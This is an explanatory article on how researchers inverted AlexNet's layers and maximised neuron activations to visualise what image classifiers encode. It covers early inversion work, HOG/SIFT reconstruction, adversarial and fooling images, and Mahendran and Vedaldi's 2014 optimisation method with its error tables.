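# Feature inversion and activation maximisation: how images were recovered from the deep layers of AlexNet

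## AlexNet's layers and two ways of turning them back into images

Feature inversion and activation maximisation are two methods for finding out what an artificial neural network computes from a picture. An image-recognition network turns a photograph into a label through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Feature inversion tries to recover a particular photograph from the list that one layer produced for it. Activation maximisation builds an image that makes a single entry in such a list as large as possible. Much of the work on both methods between 2014 and 2016 used one network, AlexNet.

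Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in the 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They entered a variant of it in that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Entries are usually scored by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%.

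### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet's input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 154,587 numbers. The image passes through eight layers with adjustable weights, five convolutional (conv1 to conv5) and then three fully connected (fc6, fc7 and fc8).

A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights, called kernels, across its input. In conv1, each kernel covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. At every position, the layer multiplies the 363 numbers under the kernel by the kernel's 363 weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle. The kernel moves four pixels at a time, which gives 55 × 55 positions. Conv1 has 96 kernels, so its output is a stack of 96 grids. Each number in the stack is the output of one neuron.

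A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged: f(x) = max(0, x). Max-pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. It shrinks each grid by keeping only the largest value in every 3 × 3 neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods two steps apart. Conv1 and conv2 also have a step that scales each value down when neighbouring kernels respond strongly at the same place.

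In a fully connected layer, each neuron has a separate weight for every number in the layer before, rather than a small set of weights that slides across it. This makes the layers large, and fc6 alone has 4,096 × 9,216 weights, over 37 million of the network's 60 million. The last layer, fc8, has one neuron per class, and its 1,000 outputs are the class scores. A final operation, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all 1,000 exponentials. Caffe, a software library for neural networks, comes with a public near-copy of AlexNet, called CaffeNet, and a sample photograph of a cat. CaffeNet gives this photograph probabilities of 31% for tabby cat, 24% for tiger cat, 12% for Egyptian cat and 10% for red fox.

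Krizhevsky and colleagues set AlexNet's weights to small random values, then trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times. After every batch of 128, they adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

The table gives the size of each layer's output in CaffeNet, as Caffe's example notebook prints it. The last column, from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), gives the size of the image patch that can influence a single number in that layer.

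| Layer | Shape of output | Numbers | Patch behind each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | one pixel |
| conv1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 | 11 × 11 pixels |
| conv2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 | 51 × 51 |
| conv3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 × 99 |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 × 131 |
| conv5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 163 × 163 |
| pool5 (conv5 after max-pooling) | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 × 195 |
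| fc6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

Other descriptions of AlexNet give slightly different figures. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the input as 224 × 224 pixels, which does not fit their kernels. A row of 227 pixels holds (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions, but the same formula gives 54.25 for 224 pixels. Their original diagram listed 253,440 neurons for conv1. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists 290,400 but keeps the 224-pixel input.

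The third column does not measure the amount of information at each stage. conv1 has nearly twice as many numbers as the image, but the network computes all of them from the image, so they cannot contain any information that the image lacked. In fc8, naming one class out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and the layer's thousand decimal numbers can hold far more than that. The rest could describe the background or the lighting as easily as the object, so experiments are needed to find out how much of the picture survives in fc8.

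### CaffeNet and the names of the layers

Most of the papers on inverting AlexNet actually used CaffeNet. BAIR, the Berkeley research group that distributes CaffeNet, describes it as AlexNet "with a minor variation". One difference is that CaffeNet pools before it rescales neighbouring responses, while AlexNet pools afterwards. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) reported a top-5 error of 20.1% for their version of CaffeNet, against AlexNet's 18.2%, and considered the changes inconsequential. That seems fair for questions about what kind of information a layer preserves, and the papers generally call both networks "AlexNet".

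The same layer name can refer to different outputs in different papers. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat each of 20 processing steps as a separate layer, so their "fc6" is the list of sums before rectification and their "relu6" is the list after it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, count eight layers and use each layer's name for the output of its last processing step. Their "FC6" is therefore the rectified list, and their "CONV5" is the 6 × 6 × 256 pooled output, which the table lists as pool5. Strictly, conv5 is the 13 × 13 × 256 output before pooling, which has almost five times as many numbers. In both papers, fc8 means the 1,000 scores before softmax.

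### Position and colour after pool5

Up to pool5, each layer's output is arranged in grids that follow the layout of the image. A number in the top left corner of a grid depends on a patch around the top left of the image, though by pool5 that patch spans most of the image's width. The fully connected layers have no grid. Each of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 takes input from the entire image, and their order is arbitrary.

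Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that AlexNet's design doesn't require these neurons to preserve an object's position or colour. Training may also have led them to discard such details, because Krizhevsky and colleagues rewarded the network for giving the same label to random crops of a photograph, mirror images of the crops, and versions with altered colour intensities. But the neurons could still keep these details. Each fc6 neuron has separate weights for the top left and the bottom right of pool5, and colour helps to tell a lemon from a lime. Layers fc6, fc7 and fc8 are the interesting ones to invert because the architecture alone doesn't determine whether they preserve position and colour.

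### Backpropagation to the pixels

Most of the methods use backpropagation, the procedure that makes training possible. It calculates how a small change in any weight would change the network's output. The same calculation can be carried back to the input to find how a small change in any pixel would change the output.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes how to calculate the gradient of a class score with respect to the image in a network similar to AlexNet. For the fc8 score for "tabby cat", the calculation starts with a derivative of 1 at that score and works backwards one layer at a time. At a fully connected layer, it multiplies by the connecting weights. At a ReLU, it keeps the derivative where the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere, since a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. At a max-pooling step,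 the largest value in each neighbourhood receives the whole derivative and the others get zero. At a convolutional layer, it slides the flipped kernel over the derivatives. One backward pass yields all 154,587 derivatives in the gradient, one for each colour value of each pixel.

To raise the score, one changes every pixel value slightly in the direction given by its derivative. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, so one then recomputes it and takes another step, often hundreds of times. The image changes while the weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. The process is only guaranteed to reach an image that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best possible one.

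### Two questions about a layer

The code of an image x at a given layer, written Φ(x), is the list of numbers that the layer outputs for x. Many papers call this a "representation". Nguyen and colleagues describe feature inversion and activation maximisation as two uses of the pixel gradient.

Inversion computes the code Φ(x₀) of a chosen photograph x₀, then searches for an image x that minimises the squared distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖². The result indicates what the layer kept about that photograph. Activation maximisation searches for an image x that makes the activation Φⱼ(x) of a chosen neuron j as large as possible. It doesn't require a photograph, and the result indicates what the neuron responds to. For example, inverting the fc8 code of a photograph of a green pepper on a cutting board uses all 1,000 scores and may recover something of the board, while maximising the "bell pepper" score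 uses only that score and concerns peppers in general.

Inversion has a target, and a distance of zero from it means that the search has succeeded completely, whereas activation maximisation has no such end point. For class neurons, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the fc8 score instead of the softmax probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and the images they got from probabilities were less clear. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted codes without a search by training a second network to turn them directly into images. In both kinds of search, following the gradient alone produces unrecognisable images, so practical versions add a natural image prior, which steers the result towards images resembling photographs.

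### Pre-images and invariance

An image that produces a given code is a pre-image of that code. The original photograph is always one, but there are usually many others, and the code can't be used to tell them apart. A layer is invariant to a change in the image if the change leaves its code the same. Similarly, adding 5 to all 1,000 scores leaves every softmax probability exactly the same, so nobody can recover the absolute level of the scores from the probabilities.

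Several steps in AlexNet discard distinctions in this way. ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. The fc6 code has 4,096 numbers, while the image has 154,587. Around any photograph where the gradient exists, there are therefore at least 154,587 − 4,096 = 150,491 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the fc6 code unchanged to first order. Most of these changes probably look like faint noise and not like anything a photographer could produce, which is one reason the code may still be informative about photographs even if it has a large set of pre-images.

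More meaningful invariance is usually approximate. Krizhevsky and colleagues took test photographs and found the training photographs with the closest codes in fc7, the last layer before the class scores. The matches for dogs and elephants showed the animals in various poses and were generally not close to the test photographs pixel by pixel.

An exact inverse, which would map every code back to the one image that produced it, therefore need not exist. A list of 4,096 numbers may also have no pre-image, meaning that no image produces it. If the layer is fc6 after rectification, any list with a negative entry is an example. This matters in practice when researchers alter codes or make them up. For the codes of real photographs, the difficulty is choosing among many candidates. Mahendran and Vedaldi generate several reconstructions from one code and compare them. Dosovitskiy and Brox's network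 approximates the expected pre-image, which is the average of all natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by how likely each is.

### Two ways to measure a reconstruction

Dosovitskiy and Brox measure image error as the distance between the pixel values of the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average distance between two images in the test set. Zero means a perfect copy, and 1 means that the reconstruction is as far from the original as an unrelated photograph typically is. A method that always returned the grey average of all photographs would be useless but would still score about 1/√2, or 0.7, because two random photographs are on average twice as far from each other, in squared distance, as either is from that average.

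To compute feature error, one feeds the reconstruction back into AlexNet and measures how far its code lies from the original's. This distance also needs a normaliser, because 0.1 is large if all codes lie close together and small if they are spread out. When Mahendran and Vedaldi report results, they divide the distance by the average distance between the codes of their 100 test images. During the search, they instead use the squared distance divided by the squared length of the target code. Other papers use other normalisers, and their percentages are comparable only where the normalisers match.

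The feature error and the image error can rank reconstructions differently. If the layer's code barely changes with position, a sharp reconstruction with the object in the wrong place may have a tiny feature error but a large image error. A blurred reconstruction with the right colours in the right places may have a modest image error but produce a quite different code.

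## Early inversion and activation maximisation, 1986 to 2014

Researchers inverted small neural networks long before AlexNet. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that one can solve for a network's input, weights or output given the other two. Running the network forwards computes the output, and training finds the weights. To find an input that produces a desired output, one can keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to adjust the input.

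Williams tried this on a tiny network that turned spelling into sounds. He trained it on seven three-letter words, then ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. Each possible letter in each position had its own input unit. He typically set these units to 0.1, made about 50 adjustments for each sound, and read off the letter with the largest value in each position. In his notation "car" and "con" begin with the same two sounds, so the vowel was ambiguous until he supplied the last consonant. After that, the correct vowel always clearly had the largest value.

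Linden and Kindermann independently developed the same method in *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989). They noted that the input the method finds is not unique and depends on where the search starts. Linden later recalled in a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion* (1992), that inversion also made it easy to generate counterexamples very near the boundary between two classes. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training data to move the boundary.

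### Many inputs for one output

People considered inversion hard mainly because generally infinitely many inputs produce the same output. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) required an exact match to the output and added a separate objective to choose among the matching inputs. For example, one could ask for the input nearest to a chosen reference point, with every value inside a sensible range.

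Earlier researchers had instead minimised the output error plus a penalty for distance from the reference point. Lu and colleagues objected that this method can't reach the target output exactly unless the reference point already produces it. Their own method needed more memory and time. The later searches on AlexNet went back to penalties and accepted an approximate match.

Another way to invert a network is to train a second one to map outputs directly to inputs. Robotics researchers did this to find the joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place. An arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. If the training data contain both solutions, a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two sets of angles, which generally puts the hand somewhere else. Christopher Bishop, who discussed this problem in 1995, proposed predicting a probability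 distribution over the possible inputs instead of a single input.

Jordan and Rumelhart had a different remedy, which Lu and colleagues also describe. They trained one network to imitate the arm, then placed a second network in front of it and trained the two together to output the same position they received as input. Any angles that led to the right position were therefore acceptable. Averaging does less harm with photographs than with robot arms, because the average of many similar candidates is a blur that may still have the right colours in the right places. Dosovitskiy and Brox later chose that average, the expected pre-image, as their target.

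### Inverting SIFT and HOG

Before AlexNet, most programs for recognising objects relied on descriptors, lists of numbers computed from an image by a hand-designed formula. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the directions of the brightness changes around each one. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) divides the image into small square cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within each cell. Both discard absolute brightness and the exact position of edges.

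In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (2011), Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez rebuilt photographs from their SIFT descriptors. For each described region, they searched a database of other images for a patch with a similar descriptor. They warped the patches into place, stitched them together, and filled the remaining gaps by smooth interpolation. People could usually tell what the original photograph showed. Weinzaepfel and his colleagues saw this as a privacy problem, because companies and researchers shared descriptors for image search without the photographs.

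Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues inverted HOG in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), whose 2013 conference version is known as HOGgles. They first tried gradient descent on the pixels but got poor results, which they blamed on HOG's sensitivity to noise and the many local minima. They then developed four other methods. The most successful uses paired dictionaries of about 1,000 small image patterns and their matching HOG patterns. To invert a HOG code, the program finds a combination of a few HOG patterns that adds up to it, then combines the matching image patterns in the same proportions.

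The table compares the methods on two measures. The first is the correlation between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original image, where 1 is perfect. The second is how often people who saw a reconstruction picked the correct object category out of 20, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Method | How it makes the image | Correlation with original | Correct category |
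|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged detections | averages the database patches that best match the code | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | computes the most likely image under a simple statistical model | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Paired dictionaries | combines image patterns matched to HOG patterns | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| Direct optimisation | searches among combinations of natural image patterns | 0.620 | 35.5% |
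| HOG glyph | draws the standard diagram of edge directions | – | 19.1% |

The two methods with the lowest pixel correlation produced the most recognisable images. Ridge regression in effect averages over all the small shifts that leave the HOG code unchanged. The resulting blur stays close to the original pixel by pixel but removes the edges that people use to recognise an object.

Vondrick and colleagues also inverted the codes of patches that a HOG-based detector had wrongly labelled as cars, and found that the reconstructions looked like cars. They concluded that a better learning algorithm or more data was unlikely to correct such errors, because HOG itself made the patches resemble cars.

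A reconstruction can also contain things that the code does not. Paired dictionaries trained on colour images often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG doesn't encode colour, because they had learned which colours usually go with which textures. The same could happen with shapes, so a car in a reconstruction is weak evidence by itself that the code resembles a car's. Here, the detector's high score was separate evidence that it did.

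### Maximising a neuron

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the name "activation maximisation" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They looked for the image x that maximises a neuron's activation among all images of a fixed length, ‖x‖ = ρ. Without this constraint, there may be no maximum. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, for example, doubling every pixel value doubles a positive activation, so the activation can grow without limit.

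They had trained their networks without labels on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient to increase a neuron's activation, rescaling the image to the average length of the training images after each step. For neurons in the third layer, they repeated this from nine random starts, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns looked like distorted digits, others like corners. However, the searches no longer converged on a single pattern with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, and AlexNet's input has over 100 times as many pixels as those patches.

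Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a slightly narrower version of AlexNet. Instead of fixing the length of the image I, they subtracted a penalty for it (an L2 penalty) and maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c is the fc8 score of class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With step size ε, one update is

I ← I + ε(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI).

Suppose λ is 0.01, ε is 1, and the score's derivative for a certain pixel value is 0.3. If the pixel value is 10, the step adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If it is 20, the step adds 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the value falls even though raising it would increase the score. The two terms cancel at 15. The penalty stops pixels from growing without limit and pulls those that hardly affect the score back towards zero. An all-zero image represents the average training image in this network, because Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted that average from every photograph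 before training. They started the search from an all-zero image and added the average back at the end.

The resulting images contained recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several views of the object in one image.

If one maximises a class's probability instead of its score, the other classes interfere, and the derivatives of softmax give the size of this effect. The probability P_c changes with its own class's score at a rate of P_c(1 − P_c), and with the score of another class k at a rate of −P_c·P_k. For Caffe's sample photograph of a cat, where the probabilities are 31% for tabby cat and 24% for tiger cat, these rates are about 0.21 and −0.07. A step that raises the tabby probability therefore also tends to lower the tiger cat score, and may remove features the two cats share.

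Maximising the score is better for finding out what a neuron responds to, but maximising the probability is better for finding out what separates its class from the others. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image made to maximise the score for "hartebeest" is likely to produce a high score for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability favours whatever distinguishes the hartebeest from other classes.

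A single hidden neuron may also be no more meaningful than a random mixture of neurons in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the photographs that most strongly activated individual AlexNet neurons, and did the same for random weighted combinations of neurons. The photographs for a combination had about as much in common as those for a single neuron. This concern applies less to fc8, where training ties each neuron to a label.

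### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, disliked activation maximisation because it needed a careful starting point and gave no information about a neuron's invariances. Their alternative, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, starts from a real photograph. They run the photograph through a network much like AlexNet, choose one activation in a convolutional layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then work back to the pixels, reversing the steps of each layer in turn:

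1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position where max-pooling found the largest value in its neighbourhood. The program records these positions, called switches, on the way up.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally.

A deconvnet image looks like a small piece of the photograph with the parts that contributed most to the activation emphasised. Zeiler and Fergus made these images for the nine strongest activations of each kernel. One kernel in the fifth layer responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet images showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

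A deconvnet uses switches from earlier layers, which are not part of the code, so it doesn't perform inversion in the sense used for AlexNet's codes. AlexNet's three pooling steps would produce 122,464 switches, each recording one of nine positions, whereas an fc6 code has only 4,096 numbers. A sharp outline in a deconvnet image may therefore come from the switches, so it isn't proof that the deep layer kept the outline.

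Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels. The two differ only at the ReLU, where the deconvnet blocks negative signals passing backward through the network, regardless of the ReLU's original input.

### Adversarial perturbations

In the same 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l:

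minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value kept between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the wrong label. They succeeded for every image they tried. On AlexNet, they turned correctly classified photographs into "ostriches" by changes that people could hardly see. Over 64 randomly chosen examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

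Random changes of this size have no such effect. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and arithmetic makes this plausible. If a tiny change to each of AlexNet's 154,587 input values raises a score by 0.0001, together the changes raise it by about 15. If the changes have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. Giving each change the same sign as the gradient for that input makes the effects add up.

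Activation maximisation can therefore start from a photograph of a bus and produce a high activation in the ostrich neuron while the picture still shows a bus. The resulting image gives no idea of what an ostrich looks like.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images from scratch that CaffeNet labelled with high confidence but that people could not recognise. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output, not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes, picks one of these at random and mutates it. The new image replaces the current best for any class where CaffeNet gives it a higher probability.

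They stored the images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel had its own three colour values, which started as random noise and mutated independently. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the program had found images that looked like television static and that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

In the indirect version, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. This network could contain functions such as sine waves, so it tended to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, and many images reached 99.99%. People who were told the label could often see features that partly explained it, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". When the researchers erased some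 of the repeated elements, the confidence often dropped slightly, so extra copies of a feature raise the probability. This may also be why activation maximisation tends to produce several pairs of fox ears.

Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on the softmax probability. They started from the average training image with a little noise added and stopped when the probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognisable.

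Some fooling images transferred between networks with quite different designs. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label that GoogLeNet gave them. Retraining CaffeNet with an extra class for fooling images lowered its median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a website that used the same kind of pattern generator into the extra class, apparently because it had learned to detect the generator's style.

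Their leading explanation is that AlexNet learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training divides the space of possible images among the 1,000 classes, and photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, so an image can lie deep inside the "baseball" region but far from any photograph. A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image, could discount such images.

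A natural image prior is a rough substitute for p(x). The L2 penalty is a very weak prior because it depends on the pixel values but not their arrangement, so shuffling a photograph's pixels into static leaves the penalty unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues added regularisation to their gradient ascent, the images became more recognisable and the network's confidence fell only slightly. Priors that depend on neighbouring pixels, such as the total variation penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi used in 2014, can penalise static more than a photograph.

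## Mahendran and Vedaldi invert AlexNet by optimising an image, 2014

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, combined a gradient search on the pixels with this kind of penalty to invert every layer of CaffeNet. Their method takes the code of a photograph at one layer and searches for a smooth image that produces nearly the same code. It uses two simple penalties as its natural image prior. Vedaldi had worked with Simonyan on activation maximisation in 2013.

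### The objective

Let Φ₀ be the code of the original photograph. The search looks for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the two codes, divided by the squared length of the target code. It is 0 if the codes match and 1 if the new image's code is all zeros. This holds for any layer, however large its numbers are.

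The second term keeps the pixel values within a normal range:

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6.

The sum covers all the colour values in the image, each measured from the average training image. With an exponent of 6, a value ten times as far from the average adds a million times as much to the sum, compared with a hundred times as much under an L2 penalty. Ordinary values therefore add very little compared with extreme ones. The penalty is necessary because most of CaffeNet's codes change little when the contrast of the whole image changes, so the first term does little to keep the values in range.

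The third term is the total variation penalty, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2).

Here i is the row and j is the column. For a colour image, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for red, green and blue. The exponent β determines how the penalty for one large jump compares with that for many small steps.

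The factor σ is the average length ‖x‖ of a photograph. The search uses an image whose pixel values are scaled down so that its length is about 1, which keeps the three terms similar in size. It multiplies this image by σ before feeding it to the network. The scale matters mostly for the first few layers, whose weights suit the usual range of pixel values.

Mahendran and Vedaldi kept λ_α at 2.16 × 10⁸ and tried three values of λ_V on CaffeNet: 0.5, 5 and 50. These numbers are hard to interpret because x is so small. Their released program, *deep goggle*, uses ordinary pixel values instead, and comparing the two sets of weights gives a σ of about 27,000. At λ_V = 50 and β = 2, an image whose brightness changes by about 10 levels per pixel everywhere then has a total variation penalty of about 1, the same as the first term would be for an all-zero code. At λ_V = 0.5, the brightness would have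 to change by about 100 levels per pixel to give the same penalty.

### Spikes and blur

If brightness rises by 10 levels in one jump along a row of pixels, the penalty is 10^β, which is 10 at β = 1 and 100 at β = 2. If it rises by the same amount in ten steps of 1, the penalty is 10 × 1^β = 10 in both cases. A sharp edge therefore gets the same penalty as a gradual slope at β = 1, but ten times the penalty at β = 2.

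In two dimensions, the length of an edge matters too. The table also includes two ways of making a spot 10 levels brighter than a flat background. One brightens a single pixel, and the other builds a cone that slopes by 1 level per pixel, so it has a radius of 10 pixels and covers about 314 pixels.

| Change in brightness | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 10 along a row, in one jump | 10 | 100 |
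| Rise of 10 along a row, in ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| One pixel brighter by 10 | 34 | 400 |
| Cone with a height of 10 | about 314 | about 314 |

At β = 1, the single bright pixel has a much lower penalty than the cone. AlexNet samples the image coarsely because its conv1 kernels move four pixels at a time and max-pooling discards further positions. The search can therefore match much of the code by changing the image at isolated points, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found "spikes" at those points in the reconstructions. At β = 2, the cone has the lower penalty. The spikes disappeared, but the image looked washed out because real edges were also heavily penalised.

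A similar trade-off arises when a program fills in an image from a few known pixels. Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014), in *A bi-level view of inpainting*, rebuilt images from about 5% of their pixels. They note that ordinary total variation tends to produce flat patches, while squared differences blur the edges.

Exponents below 1 would fit the statistics of photographs better, since most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and a few differ a lot, but they would also make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 for their measurements. The penalty is then quadratic and, strictly, no longer total variation, as they later pointed out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016). This penalty suppresses fine detail in general, so a soft edge in one of their reconstructions could come from either the code or the penalty.

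### The search

The search starts from random noise, so the code is its only source of information about the particular photograph. At each step, backpropagation gives the gradient ∇E of the whole objective with respect to the pixels, and the program makes two updates:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x)

x ← x + μ

Here η is the step size, and μ is a running total of recent steps in which older ones gradually fade. This method is called momentum. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps build up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their original size, which speeds up the search along steady slopes. The steps largely cancel when the gradient keeps reversing, which reduces swinging back and forth across narrow valleys.

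For the CaffeNet images, Mahendran and Vedaldi took 100 steps at the initial step size, 200 at a tenth of it and 100 at a hundredth. The program resets μ to zero whenever the step size changes, so that the old momentum doesn't carry the image too far. It adds the average training image back at the end.

Such a search can end in a poor local minimum, but Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that it was reasonable to try, because gradient descent trains such networks successfully and training is arguably the harder problem.

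### A test on HOG

Before turning to CaffeNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on HOG and dense SIFT, a version of SIFT that describes points on a regular grid. They first rewrote both as small convolutional networks so that backpropagation could calculate the derivatives. In these networks, filters measure the brightness change in each direction, a step resembling a ReLU assigns the changes to directions, and pooling adds them up within each cell. The results were numerically indistinguishable from those of the standard software.

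Mahendran and Vedaldi's method inverted HOG features with an average feature error of 28% on 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with 66% for HOGgles, the paired-dictionary method of Vondrick and colleagues. HOGgles took two to three seconds per image, while the new method took 60 seconds on the same processor and about a tenth of that on a graphics processor. Vondrick and colleagues had found that direct optimisation did no better than paired dictionaries. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the choice of regulariser and the ability to compute derivatives were important.

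The comparison favours Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, because it minimises something close to feature error, while HOGgles produces an image without checking its HOG code. When Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the two methods by image error, HOGgles scored 0.61 and Mahendran and Vedaldi's method 0.63, so the method's much better match to the HOG code did not bring a better match to the pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the HOG test in 2016 with a revised method and a different normaliser, and the gap in feature error was smaller, with 36.6% for their method and 60.1% for HOGgles.

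Small changes to a code can make it much easier to invert. HOG assigns each brightness change entirely to one of 18 directions. When Mahendran and Vedaldi divided the change between neighbouring directions, as SIFT does, the error fell from 28% to 11%. A likely reason is that with all-or-nothing assignment, turning an edge slightly usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which way to turn it. Dense SIFT also had an error of 11%, but its reconstructions were considerably more detailed than the modified HOG's. Codes with equal feature errors can therefore preserve different amounts of detail, which also matters when comparing the layers of AlexNet.

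### Feature error on AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted all 20 processing steps of CaffeNet for 100 validation photographs, which were not used to train it. The table shows the average feature error for some of the steps, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' codes. Bold type marks the penalty they chose for each step, based on both the images and the errors.

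| Layer | Weak penalty (λ_V = 0.5) | Medium (λ_V = 5) | Strong (λ_V = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| fc6, rectified | 15.8 | 13.7 | **18.7** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
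| fc7, rectified | 10.5 | 10.8 | **15.5** |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

With the chosen penalties, most errors were below 20%, so the network was not much harder to invert than HOG, despite its many layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi found this somewhat surprising.

Making the penalty 100 times stronger raised the error at conv1 from 10% to 41%, but at fc6 only from 12% to 19%. The conv1 code records fine detail that a smooth image can't reproduce. It seems that at fc6 a fairly smooth image can produce almost the same code as a detailed photograph.

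The error is lowest at fc8, even though fc8 holds no more information about the image than fc7. CaffeNet computes fc8 from fc7 alone, so any two images with the same fc7 code also have the same fc8 code. The set of pre-images can therefore only stay the same or grow from one layer to the next. At fc8, the search can adjust 154,587 pixel values to match 1,000 numbers, so a low error mainly indicates that many different images match the code closely.

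With the weak penalty, the error at fc8 fell further, to 5.3%, but the image hardly resembled anything natural. An unnatural image can thus be closer to the photograph's code than a more natural-looking reconstruction is, much as the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues could receive higher confidence than photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi decided partly by eye how much accuracy to give up for a natural appearance, because they wanted images that people could interpret.

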